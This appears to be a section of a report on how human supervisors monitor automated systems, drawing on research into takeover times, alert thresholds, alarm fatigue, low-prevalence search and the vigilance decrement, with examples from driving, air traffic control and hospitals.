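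The developer can give the supervisor more time to watch the system by making the car brake earlier and more gently. At 2.5 m/s², the car would start braking at 80 metres, which gives the supervisor 1.3 seconds. The supervisor can also gain time by keeping a foot over the brake. If that cuts the response to half a second, even the system that brakes at 4 m/s² leaves about 0.3 seconds to watch it.

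### Measured takeover times

One second is an optimistic response time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Take-over time was measured from the request to take over, or the start of a critical event, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the means for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

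To see what makes drivers slower, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Condition | Average increase in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Visual request only, compared with sound or vibration* | 1.41 s |
| A long time available to respond, compared with a short one | 1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 s |
| First takeover, compared with the second | 1.00 s |
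| No request, so that the driver has to notice the problem | 0.58 s |
| Other traffic around* | 0.49 s |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 s |

\* Based on five or fewer studies.

Age had no consistent effect. The second row may be misleading, because people with more time may choose to use it. The longest mean, 19.79 seconds, came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown. The mean was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency.

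Even 2.25 seconds is too slow for the braking example. When the car fails to start its normal braking at 67 metres, the driver has 1.7 seconds to start braking hard and still stop before the obstacle. A driver who takes 2.25 seconds hits it at about 12 m/s, and one who takes 2.72 seconds hits it at about 16 m/s. A trained supervisor who is watching the road should be faster than participants who were reading or holding a phone, but the mean was still 2.46 seconds in conditions without a side task.

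A policy based on the mean would also fail many drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individuals could be much slower than the study averages, and that collisions come from these outliers. An organisation that sets a deadline should therefore use the response time of its slowest supervisors on a bad day. Martens and Zhang add that the meta-analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. Liang (2025) nevertheless credits the meta-analysis with finding that drivers with more time take over better as well as more slowly. The evidence for better takeovers comes from an earlier review of eleven studies, which judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver.

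Reaction times measured in the laboratory can also be too short for faults that develop gradually. In an experiment, a sound or a brake light tells the participant when to react. On the road, as Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* explains, a driver reacts when events violate expectations, and when a situation develops slowly it is often unclear when to start measuring the response time. Methods that assume a fixed response time then predict that drivers react earlier than they do. In 2026 Waymo and TU Delft published a fuller model of a careful driver, which also simulates how the driver's beliefs change and whether the driver brakes, swerves or does both.

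*The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a driving simulator to study faults that can occur without a warning. The automated car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, and a warning appeared in only half of the drives. The analysis covered 50 people, who each completed four drives. Beforehand, 90% of them agreed at least slightly that they could resume control if needed. Their trust in the automation fell after they experienced the failures, and whether a warning appeared affected their trust during the drives more than the amount of traffic did. Drivers who expect a warning have less reason to watch for faults that occur without one.

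### When the intervention causes the harm

Two Tesla robotaxis crashed in Austin after human operators took control remotely. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarises the company's reports to the US road-safety regulator. In July 2025, a car had stopped at the side of a street and would not move forward, so the safety monitor on board asked for support. A remote operator took over, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator drove the stationary car straight into a construction barricade at 9 mph, scraping a fender and a tyre. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, neither car had passengers.

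Both cars needed help, since a robotaxi that won't move is useless and may block the street. But neither was about to hit anything, so the operators had no deadline like the one in the braking example. They could have kept the cars still until they had strong evidence that the path was clear, because moving a safely stopped car is riskier than leaving it where it is.

In the third such crash, in Houston in May 2026, an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end road hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph (Electrek, *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, 2026). By November, Motorhead, a commentator critical of Tesla, had used the crash reports to count five crashes with a remote operator driving (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026). In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over.

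These cases show that remote driving can cause a crash, but not how often it does. Electrek notes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but that is because the reports only cover collisions. Tesla doesn't publish the number of interventions that went well, so nobody outside the company can estimate the operators' failure rate, which is the figure to add to the threshold for a takeover.

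Waymo limits what its remote staff can do. In a February 2026 letter to a US senator, quoted by Electrek, the company wrote that these staff give guidance that the car may accept or reject. Specially trained staff can also move a stuck car forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, but Waymo said it had never used this function outside training. A low speed limit gives the operator more time to notice a mistake and makes a collision less harmful, though the Houston crash also happened at 2 mph.

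### Waiting as a way of testing

Another reason to wait during testing is that an intervention hides what the system would have done. If the driver in the braking example always brakes at 80 metres, the log will record one intervention per obstacle but not how often the system would have failed.

The expected-cost rule can include the value of finding out. If seeing what the system does is worth V, in the same unit as the costs, the threshold becomes

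(C_FA + V) / (C_FA + C_M)

If a missed fault is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises from 2% to 3.9% when the information is worth as much as avoiding one false alarm. It reaches 10% only if the information is worth about four times that. When a missed fault could kill someone, C_M is so large that information of ordinary value hardly changes the threshold. The risk may also fall on other road users, who gain little from the test and have not agreed to take part.

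Waiting until the last safe moment also doesn't always show whether an intervention was needed. If the driver of the system that normally brakes at 67 metres waits until 53 metres, the driver learns whether it started braking on time. If it didn't, the driver has to take over, even though the system might have started braking at 40 metres and still stopped in time at 5 m/s². The intervention would then have been a false alarm, but the test drive could not have shown this.

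Developers can study those last metres without endangering anyone, on a closed track with a soft obstacle or in simulation. Waymo, for example, simulated conflicts based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided 75% of the collisions, while a model of an always-attentive human driver avoided 62.5%. The results depend on how accurately the simulation represents the car and everyone around it, so developers still need some road data to check it. They can collect this data at low speeds with nobody nearby, where waiting carries little risk, or where the system acts early enough for the supervisor to correct it.

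## Setting the alerts that prompt the supervisor

Many supervisors have a device that monitors the system and sounds an alert when a measurement crosses a limit. Collision warnings, hospital monitors and air traffic conflict alerts all work this way. Setting the limit involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed faults as setting the supervisor's own threshold. But an alert prevents harm only if the supervisor acts on it, so the best limit also depends on how people respond to alerts.

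### Two thresholds in series

The device compares its measurement with a threshold and either sounds or stays silent. The supervisor then looks at the system and applies a second threshold to decide whether to intervene. A fault is more likely after an alert than during silence, so the supervisor should need less evidence of their own to intervene after an alert.

Suppose a device with a d′ of 2 watches the 10,000 actions in the earlier example, using the threshold of 1.34 that would be best if it acted alone. The probability of a fault is about 8% after an alert and 0.3% without one. If the supervisor has separate evidence, also with a d′ of 2, the best threshold for intervening is about 0.3 after an alert and 2.0 without one. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, 2010) reports that people in experiments adjust their threshold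 in this direction, but not far enough.

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) used signal detection theory to analyse an alerting device and its human supervisor as two noisy channels whose errors are partly correlated. They showed that the pair does not perform best at the setting designers usually choose, which gives the device alone the best balance of detections and false alerts.

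One reason is that a false alert does less harm when somebody checks it. If the device can stop the system by itself, every false alert causes a needless stop, but a supervisor who looks first may need only a glance to dismiss a false alert, so the device can sound more often. The table shows the best device threshold for a supervisor who looks only when alerted. The burden of a check is expressed relative to that of a needless stop, which is set at 1.

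| Cost of one check | Best device threshold | Alerts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 2,490 | 1,500 |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 1,540 | 1,890 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1,030 | 2,260 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 670 | 2,670 |

When a check costs half as much as a needless stop, the supervisor no longer provides any benefit. A device that stopped the system by itself would cost 2,170.

These figures assume that the supervisor checks every alert with the same care, however many there are. If checks are free, a device threshold of 0.7 costs 280 less than one of 1.34. That saving disappears if the supervisor skips more than 8% of the alerts at the lower setting. This is why Sorkin and Woods want designers to consider the operator's workload when choosing the setting. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, draw the stronger conclusion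 from the 1985 analysis that the human and device together may do better than the human alone only if the device gives relatively few false alerts.

It is hard to keep false alerts low when faults are rare. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have a low predictive value, meaning that only a small share of their alerts are real. For half of its alerts to be real, the device in the example would have to miss 82% of the faults, or 29% if its d′ were 3. In computer security, as many as 99% of the alerts from intrusion detection systems are false, according to *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023).

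### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, distinguished two ways of depending on a device. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance is holding back when the device is silent. In his account, false alerts should reduce compliance because people learn that alerts are often wrong. Missed faults should reduce reliance because people learn that faults can occur without an alert and start watching the system themselves.

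*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two effects are separate. In the experiment, 32 students had to keep a drifting ball centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. After 20 practice trials, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure. One group had no aid, and the other three had voice alerts of differing quality. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

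| Aid | Failures signalled | False alerts | Average time to report a failure | Students' d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Always correct | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| 60% correct, misses failures | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |
| 60% correct, gives false alerts | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |

Students did worse with the aid that gave false alerts than with no aid, even though it signalled every failure. Compliance fell, as Meyer's account predicts. These students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.37 seconds for those whose aid missed failures but never gave a false alert.

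Reliance fell too, which the account does not predict. The aid with false alerts never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But they evidently kept looking at the gauge, because their average tracking error before any alert was 243, compared with 131 or less for students with a perfect aid or none. Students whose aid missed failures had a tracking error of 182, but the difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant.

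Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alerts do more damage than missed faults partly because they are more noticeable. An operator who checks a false alert sees the mistake at once, but may notice a missed fault much later or never. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made the two errors equally noticeable in a drone task with 68 participants. Trust fell by a similar amount with both. Compliance was lower with the aid that gave false alerts, and reliance was lower with the aid that missed faults, as in Meyer's original account.

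False alerts don't always make performance worse. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer a cursor while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment the alerting system made as many false alerts as misses, and in another it made four times as many false alerts as misses. With more false alerts, the pilots complied less readily, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. Wickens and Colcombe had expected that slower responses might improve accuracy, because a conflict becomes clearer as the aircraft get closer. The students in the gauge experiment gained nothing from a delay, since a failure was as visible at the start as later.

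The eye-tracking study *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) found a pattern closer to Meyer's. It used aids that were 60% correct. With the aid that missed faults, pilots looked away from their surveillance task more, while with the aid that gave false alerts, they were slower to look at the gauges after an alert.

People also judge some misses more harshly than others. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) asked participants to rate a simulated AI that highlighted the people it detected in image sequences of people near railway tracks. Where the people were in relation to the tracks influenced the ratings most, although the instructions had said that the AI could not process this. The preference makes sense, since failing to detect someone on the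 tracks is far more dangerous. But a detector that happens to miss only people far from the tracks in a test may get an undeserved good rating, and its supervisors may then rely on it when someone is on the tracks.

### How reliable an aid needs to be

A common rule of thumb is that an aid may not be worth using if it is right less than 70% of the time. *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, by Schuler and Yang, attributes this estimate to a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. But Wickens and Colcombe note that operators may keep depending on a poor aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

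The 70% figure is hard to apply to real operations, where faults are much rarer than in the laboratory. In the 10,000-action example, the device with a threshold of 1.34 is right about 91% of the time, but 92% of its alerts are false. A device that never gave an alert would be right 99% of the time. An organisation should therefore check the share of alerts that are correct and the share of faults the device misses, and compare the supervisor's performance with and without the device.

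Predictive values also explain behaviour better. A meta-analysis in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) found that people followed alerts without checking about 7 percentage points more often for every 10-point rise in the alerts' predictive value. For the same rise in the predictive value of silence, they relied on silence without checking about 9 points more often. People checked more often when the aid was less reliable, as a designer would hope.

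The averages, however, can hide large differences between people. Schuler and Yang gave 41 students an aid for spotting threats in drone photos. It was right in 80 of 100 trials, and 70% of its alerts marked a real threat. The average rate of following an alert without checking rose from 29% to 54% over the experiment. But by the last quarter, about 15 students followed alerts without checking more than 90% of the time, and about as many did so less than 10% of the time. No single device threshold suits both groups. If half the supervisors check every alert and the other half act on it at once, more false alerts will waste the first group's time and lead the second to intervene needlessly.

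### The "cry wolf" effect in air traffic control

In the "cry wolf" effect, false alerts make people respond more slowly to real ones or ignore them. Air traffic control is a good place to look for this effect outside the laboratory because computers record the alerts, the flight paths and the controllers' instructions.

The US Federal Aviation Administration asked for a study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) examined 607 conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft are about to come too close, and 178 low-altitude warnings from facilities that handled aircraft either en route or near airports.

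| | Conflict alerts | Low-altitude warnings |
|---|---|---|
| No response, en route | 62% | 91% |
| No response, near airports | 44% | 61% |
| Controller acted before the alert, where there was a response | 67% | 68% |
| Estimated share that gave the controller no useful information | 81–87% | 87–97% |

None of the alerts without a response led to an operational error, and many ended so quickly that the problem must have resolved itself or the controller had already dealt with it. The controllers were watching the radar themselves and often saw the conflict before the computer detected it, so the first two rows don't necessarily show that they ignored the alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues still warned that so many useless alerts could make controllers less sensitive to real ones.

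In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) directly tested whether controllers learn to ignore alerts when more of them are false, using 497 conflict alerts from five facilities. Overall, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss more true ones or respond later, and their aircraft were no more likely to lose the required separation. The share of false alerts is lower than in the 2007 study because that study's figure also included alerts to real conflicts that gave the controller no new information.

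Five facilities is a small sample for this comparison, and the ones with more false alerts may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that the damage depends on what else the supervisor can see. The students in the gauge experiment had a second task that competed for their attention, while monitoring traffic is the controller's main job. Ignoring an alert does little harm when the controller already knows about the conflict, but it can do much more when the supervisor depends on the alert to notice the problem. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, add that controllers sometimes wait after an alert to gather more information, so a slow response isn't always a sign of distrust.

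An alert's sound can also matter. Controllers may start to disregard other warnings that sound the same as frequent false conflict alerts, according to *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of 315 short-term conflict alerts recorded in West African airspace over 11 months.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Intensive care nurses listen for alerts from many patients' monitors and often can't see the patient when one sounds. An international standard for medical equipment defines an alert as actionable if staff are expected to intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract a patient's decline. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025), fewer than 23% of intensive care alerts meet this definition. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) reports that 72% to 99% of alerts needed no action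 in earlier observational studies, and up to 94% in recent reviews.

An alert can be accurate and still need no action. For example, a patient's oxygen level may dip below the limit and recover within seconds. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research that counted 950 to 987 alerts per patient per day, of which 71% were valid and 15% false. Better sensors would remove false alerts, but removing alerts for real dips that need no treatment requires a different limit or a delay before the alert sounds.

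Alarm fatigue is the loss of responsiveness that can follow from too many alerts. Much of the evidence for it comes from staff's own reports. *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* (2026) reports that 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians surveyed in intensive care at a Brazilian hospital said frequent false alerts reduced their attention or response. *Call for Decision Support for Electrocardiographic Alarm Administration* cites figures from the Joint Commission, a US hospital accreditor, of 98 alarm-related incidents, including 80 deaths, over about three years. These figures show that alarm problems can be fatal, but they don't measure how many of the deaths fewer alerts would have prevented.

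Staff may also override the device's threshold. In *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi*, observers saw nurses set the limits to very high or low values, or turn the alerts off, to reduce the beeping. A low threshold meant to catch every fault can therefore lead to more missed faults than a higher one would.

### Looser limits and delays

Hospitals can reduce alerts by loosening the limits or by making the device wait before it sounds. Like the extra glance discussed earlier, a delay gives a brief dip in the reading time to correct itself before anyone has to respond. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports that 87% of 565,413 alerts in a Kenyan neonatal unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those, but every remaining alert would have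 sounded 30 seconds later.

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* used recorded alerts to estimate how many fewer there would be with each change.

| Alert | Change of limit | Fewer alerts with the new limit | With a 10-second delay | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen | 90% to 88% | 30% | 42% | 55% |
| Low systolic blood pressure | 80 to 75 mmHg | 68% | 11% | 72% |
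| Slow heart rate | 40 to 35 beats per minute | 8% | 55% | 97% |

The estimates are upper bounds, because the data don't show which patients would have crossed the new limit anyway. They also leave out the harm from missed or late alerts. In a survey cited by the same study, anaesthetists considered 88% a reasonable oxygen limit, but their average limits for blood pressure and heart rate were 86 mmHg and 48 beats per minute. The existing limits of 80 and 40 were already looser, so loosening them further is hard to justify by the number of alerts alone.

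A hospital that changes its limits should therefore also measure how its patients do. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a Mayo Clinic project that changed oxygen limits and delays in steps, collecting 30 patient-days of data for each. The project recorded the number of alerts per patient-hour and the share of time the babies' oxygen level stayed within the target range, which was the same throughout.

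Reducing the number of alerts does not always relieve alarm fatigue. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, changed the default settings of heart monitors in an intensive care unit and trained the nurses, but concluded that these measures were not enough to reduce the fatigue. Tailoring limits to each patient's condition seems more promising. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, tailored limits produced fewer alerts than the manufacturer's settings, and care providers rated their workload lower. Tailoring also helps the device distinguish faults from normal behaviour. For example, a patient whose heart is normally slow can have a lower limit without any loss of safety.

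### Graded alerts

A device with two thresholds can give a mild alert for weak evidence and an urgent one for strong evidence. The supervisor then knows how likely a fault is and can decide what to interrupt. Sorkin and Woods suggested such likelihood alerts, and Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested them on people steering a cursor and monitoring a display of numbers. They concluded that graded alerts can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their workload.

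However, Wickens and Colcombe later found no overall benefit from three alert levels compared with two. Pilots responded faster with the three-level alert when the steering task was easy, but more slowly when it was hard. This is a serious drawback, because a supervisor needs help most when busy.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested whether graded alerts are more useful when the device giving them is less reliable. In a simulation of subway security, 18 graduate students looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of bags. The device was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, with six students at each level. It gave either two messages ("danger" and "safe") or four. The table shows what the four messages meant for every 100 bags, 30 of which contained a forbidden item.

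| Message | Bags, 70% reliable | Share with an item | Bags, 90% reliable | Share with an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 13 | 69% | 27 | 89% |
| Warning | 29 | 41% | 7 | 43% |
| Possible safe | 35 | 20% | 9 | 22% |
| Safe | 23 | 9% | 57 | 2% |

At 90% reliability, students with four messages had a d′ of 1.87, which was lower than that of students with two messages and lower than the 2.56 the device would have achieved alone. At 70% and 80%, the two formats did not differ significantly. Zhou recommends graded alerts for less reliable devices, but this advice rests mostly on what the students said they preferred. Each group had only six people, so even the result at 90% needs confirming in a larger study.

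The result is somewhat odd because four messages contain at least as much information as two. A student could have treated "warning" as "danger" and "possible safe" as "safe" and done just as well. At 90% reliability only 16 bags in 100 got an intermediate message, so the extra levels could add little. Zhou suggests that they caused stress and confusion. An organisation that adds a level should therefore tell supervisors what to do differently when they see it.

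Alert levels can also indicate urgency instead of likelihood. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended alerts that become more conspicuous as a conflict gets closer. They also recommended a snooze function, so that a controller who has already dealt with a conflict can silence the alert but see it again if the situation gets worse.

### Two-stage alerts

A second device can also reduce false alerts by checking the first one's alerts before anyone hears them, as in the two-stage classifiers some AI agents use. In the 10,000-action example, a first device with a threshold of 0.7 could pass its 2,490 alerts to a second with the same d′ of 2. If the second used the best threshold for those cases, the supervisor would hear about 670 alerts, of which 82 would be real. A single device with the same number of false alerts would catch only 67 faults.

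The gain depends on the second device having separate evidence. If both devices read the same faulty sensor, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second will confirm most of the first one's false alerts. The second check also leaves the supervisor less time to respond, and if it wrongly dismisses a fault, the supervisor is never alerted.

### Letting supervisors set the threshold

Designers often let users choose the alert threshold. The user may know things the designer doesn't, such as how much harm a missed fault would do on a particular day. Botzer and colleagues tested whether people can use such knowledge to set the threshold well. In the first of two experiments, 72 engineering students set the threshold of a device that marked products as faulty or intact. They knew the fault rate, which was either 15% or 85%, and the penalties for errors. They lost 120 points for one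 type of error and 50 for the other, and had to respond when the researchers swapped the penalties.

The best threshold, measured as the logarithm of β, differed by 3.5 between the two fault rates, but the students moved theirs by only about 1.9. They responded even less to the costs, moving their threshold by less than 0.5 when they should have moved it by 1.7. They still gave the costs too little weight after practicing the task.

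The students' losses depended on the information on the screen. One group saw the predictive values of each setting they considered, meaning how likely a fault was when the device did or didn't signal one. A second group saw how often the device would signal faulty and intact products, which is how manufacturers usually describe a detector. A third saw neither. The average loss per product was 8.67 points in the first group, 9.87 in the second and 11.75 in the third, though only the difference between the first and third was statistically significant. Students who saw the predictive values adjusted almost correctly to the fault rate but still largely ignored the costs.

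Botzer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lehto and colleagues in which people who set their own threshold did almost as well as those with an automatic optimal one. But those who set their own moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

Supervisors at work have less information than these students. Meyer and Sheridan (2017) point out in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that the correct setting is hard to work out, especially because people react strongly to false alerts, and that the information it depends on is hard to collect. A supervisor who oversees 100 actions a day with the device in the example gets about nine false alerts a day, while the device misses a fault only about once every four days. After a week, the supervisor has dozens of reasons to raise the threshold and perhaps one or two to lower it, even if the current setting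 is the best one.

An organisation can collect this information from all its supervisors and use it to calculate a default limit. Supervisors can still adjust the limit for a case they know more about, as nurses do for a patient with a naturally slow heart. When they do, the screen should show the expected number of missed faults next to the number of false alerts, since the supervisor would otherwise notice mainly the false alerts.

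## Where supervisors put the threshold in practice

Most supervisors get their threshold from instructions, experience and habit rather than calculation. Psychologists have measured how far these thresholds tend to be from the best one. Much of the evidence comes from students doing short computer tasks, and some of it applies to trained staff better than the rest.

### Moving the threshold too little

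People raise their threshold when faults become rarer or false alarms have worse consequences, but not far enough. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", after the β in the formula. Botzer and colleagues found it in an experiment where students set a device's threshold, and *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026) reports the same tendency in a larger sample, with about 200 people in each condition. These participants adjusted their thresholds to their expectations and to the rewards on offer, but always by less than would have earned them the most.

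Frequency also tends to influence people more than the stakes do. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but when frequency and reward conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect.

A supervisor who adjusts too little for the rarity of faults sets the threshold too low and raises too many false alarms. Adjusting too little for the harm from a missed fault has the opposite effect, so more faults get through. In the 10,000-action example, faults are rare and missing one is harmful, so the two errors partly cancel. A supervisor who adjusted in the same proportions as the students would use a threshold of 1.67 instead of 1.34, miss 37 faults instead of 26, and raise about 470 false alarms instead of 890. The total harm from misses and false alarms would be only 7% above the minimum.

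The errors don't cancel out when a missed fault is catastrophic. If a missed fault were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a supervisor using the best threshold would miss one or two faults. This supervisor would miss 22, and the total harm from missed faults and false alarms would be more than three times the minimum.

An organisation can avoid much of the problem by calculating the threshold itself and telling supervisors which signs to act on. If it only stresses how bad a missed fault would be, supervisors have to adjust the threshold to the consequences themselves, which is the adjustment people make least well. Trained staff may fall short by a different amount, because the people in these experiments were mostly playing for points and had little time to learn the consequences of their mistakes.

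### Missing rare faults

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to this in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. The miss rate rose four-fold when they reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

A higher miss rate can be reasonable when faults are rare. If both errors are equally bad and d′ is 2, a supervisor using the best threshold misses 16% of faults when half of all cases are faults, and 90% when only 1% are. Raising the threshold because targets are rare is a mistake when a missed target does far more harm than a false alarm, as with a bomb or a tumour.

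*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each was between a condition in which 1–30% of cases contained a target and one in which 40–60% did. When targets were rare, the threshold was 1.8 standard deviations higher on average, while sensitivity hardly changed. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to find larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

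The shift was larger when people learned after each case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, the feedback is mostly that there was nothing to find, so people expect to find nothing next time. Without feedback, the shift can disappear. In some tasks where people classify one item at a time, it reverses, and people start to count milder cases as targets. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that laboratory studies may overstate the shift for jobs with little immediate feedback.

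Supervisors differ in how much of this feedback they get. A radiologist may not learn for months whether a scan was really clear, but a test driver who doesn't intervene sees within seconds that nothing happened. If the laboratory pattern holds in practice, the driver's threshold should rise more than the radiologist's.

How often each type of fault occurs also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A supervisor who often corrects small steering errors may still be badly prepared for a sensor failure that happens once a year.

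Studies of professionals also support this laboratory finding. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and others in which drivers noticed fewer road hazards when hazards were rare. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. However, most of the studies they combined used target rates of 2–5%, whereas *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women in breast screening. Screeners can also look at an image for as long as they like, while a fault in a moving machine may be visible only briefly.

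Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches of rare targets without feedback. This also increased false alarms, as one would expect from a lower threshold.

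Regular simulator sessions with many faults make sense for supervisors where missed faults are much worse than false alarms. The simulated faults should include the rarest types. The evidence for planting occasional test cases in the normal workload is weaker. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

People may also stop looking too soon. According to a leading account of the effect, searchers have one threshold for calling something a target and another for giving up, so they can miss a rare target they would have recognised had they kept looking. For supervisors who inspect finished work, a checklist of places to look addresses this problem more directly than a reminder to be suspicious.

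### Detection over a long watch

The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed in 1948 that people detect fewer brief signals the longer they keep watch, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. He found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then.

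Researchers still disagree about whether supervisors miss more faults over time because they become less able to recognise them or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting them. In experiments published in 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline in detections to a rising threshold, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who had people watch a moving clock hand for brief pauses, found that d′, a measure of the ability to distinguish signals from noise, fell.

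In 1979, Raja Parasuraman proposed that the type of task explained the difference. In his analysis, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, such as the usual loudness of a tone. But a later meta-analysis by See and colleagues (1995), covering 138 conditions from 42 studies, found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, including many that did not fit Parasuraman's description.

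Many of these losses may be an artefact of how researchers calculate d′, which they estimate from the share of signals detected and the share of false alarms. False alarms should increase when sensitivity falls and decrease when the threshold rises. But *Beyond detection rate* (2025) points out that if observers raise almost no false alarms to begin with, the rate can hardly decrease, and the two explanations become impossible to tell apart.

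Suppose an observer's d′ stays at 3 while the threshold rises from 2.5 to 3 standard deviations above the normal peak. Detections fall from 69% to 50%. In 50 normal cases, the expected number of false alarms falls from 0.3 to 0.07, so the researcher will probably count none in either period. The calculated d′ then falls by 0.5, although only the threshold has changed.

Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to report words for four-legged animals. For one group, the non-target words included some for animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. When the researchers looked only at responses to the targets and these lures, the threshold still rose over time but sensitivity did not fall. Critics replied that the paper ignored much of the earlier evidence, and Klein and Feltmate think rejecting sensitivity losses altogether goes too far.

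A third possibility is that people sometimes stop watching. In a study that varied signal strength, McCarley and Yamani found evidence of lower sensitivity, a higher threshold and more lapses, in which observers missed even strong signals. When other researchers applied the same method to a large existing data set, lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity.

All three lead to missed faults, but they need different remedies. Breaks and shorter shifts should help most with lapses. Parasuraman considered it harmful to make supervisors compare readings from memory, so where they have to do this, the display can show a normal reading next to the current one.

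The threshold may rise during a watch partly because people start out expecting too many faults and gradually adjust to the real rate. Gawron reports that newly trained operators show a much larger decline than experienced ones, possibly because their training contained many signals in a short time. Training with a more realistic rate reduced the decline. This finding conflicts with the simulator sessions recommended for rare faults, so trainers should tell supervisors that faults are much rarer in real operation, and should judge the sessions by performance in the following weeks.

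Feedback during the watch can also help. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reports that sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and 0.40 with it during an 18-minute task. The threshold also rose less with feedback. This feedback was periodic, unlike the verdicts after every case that made people miss more rare targets. Planted faults would let an organisation give its supervisors similar summaries.

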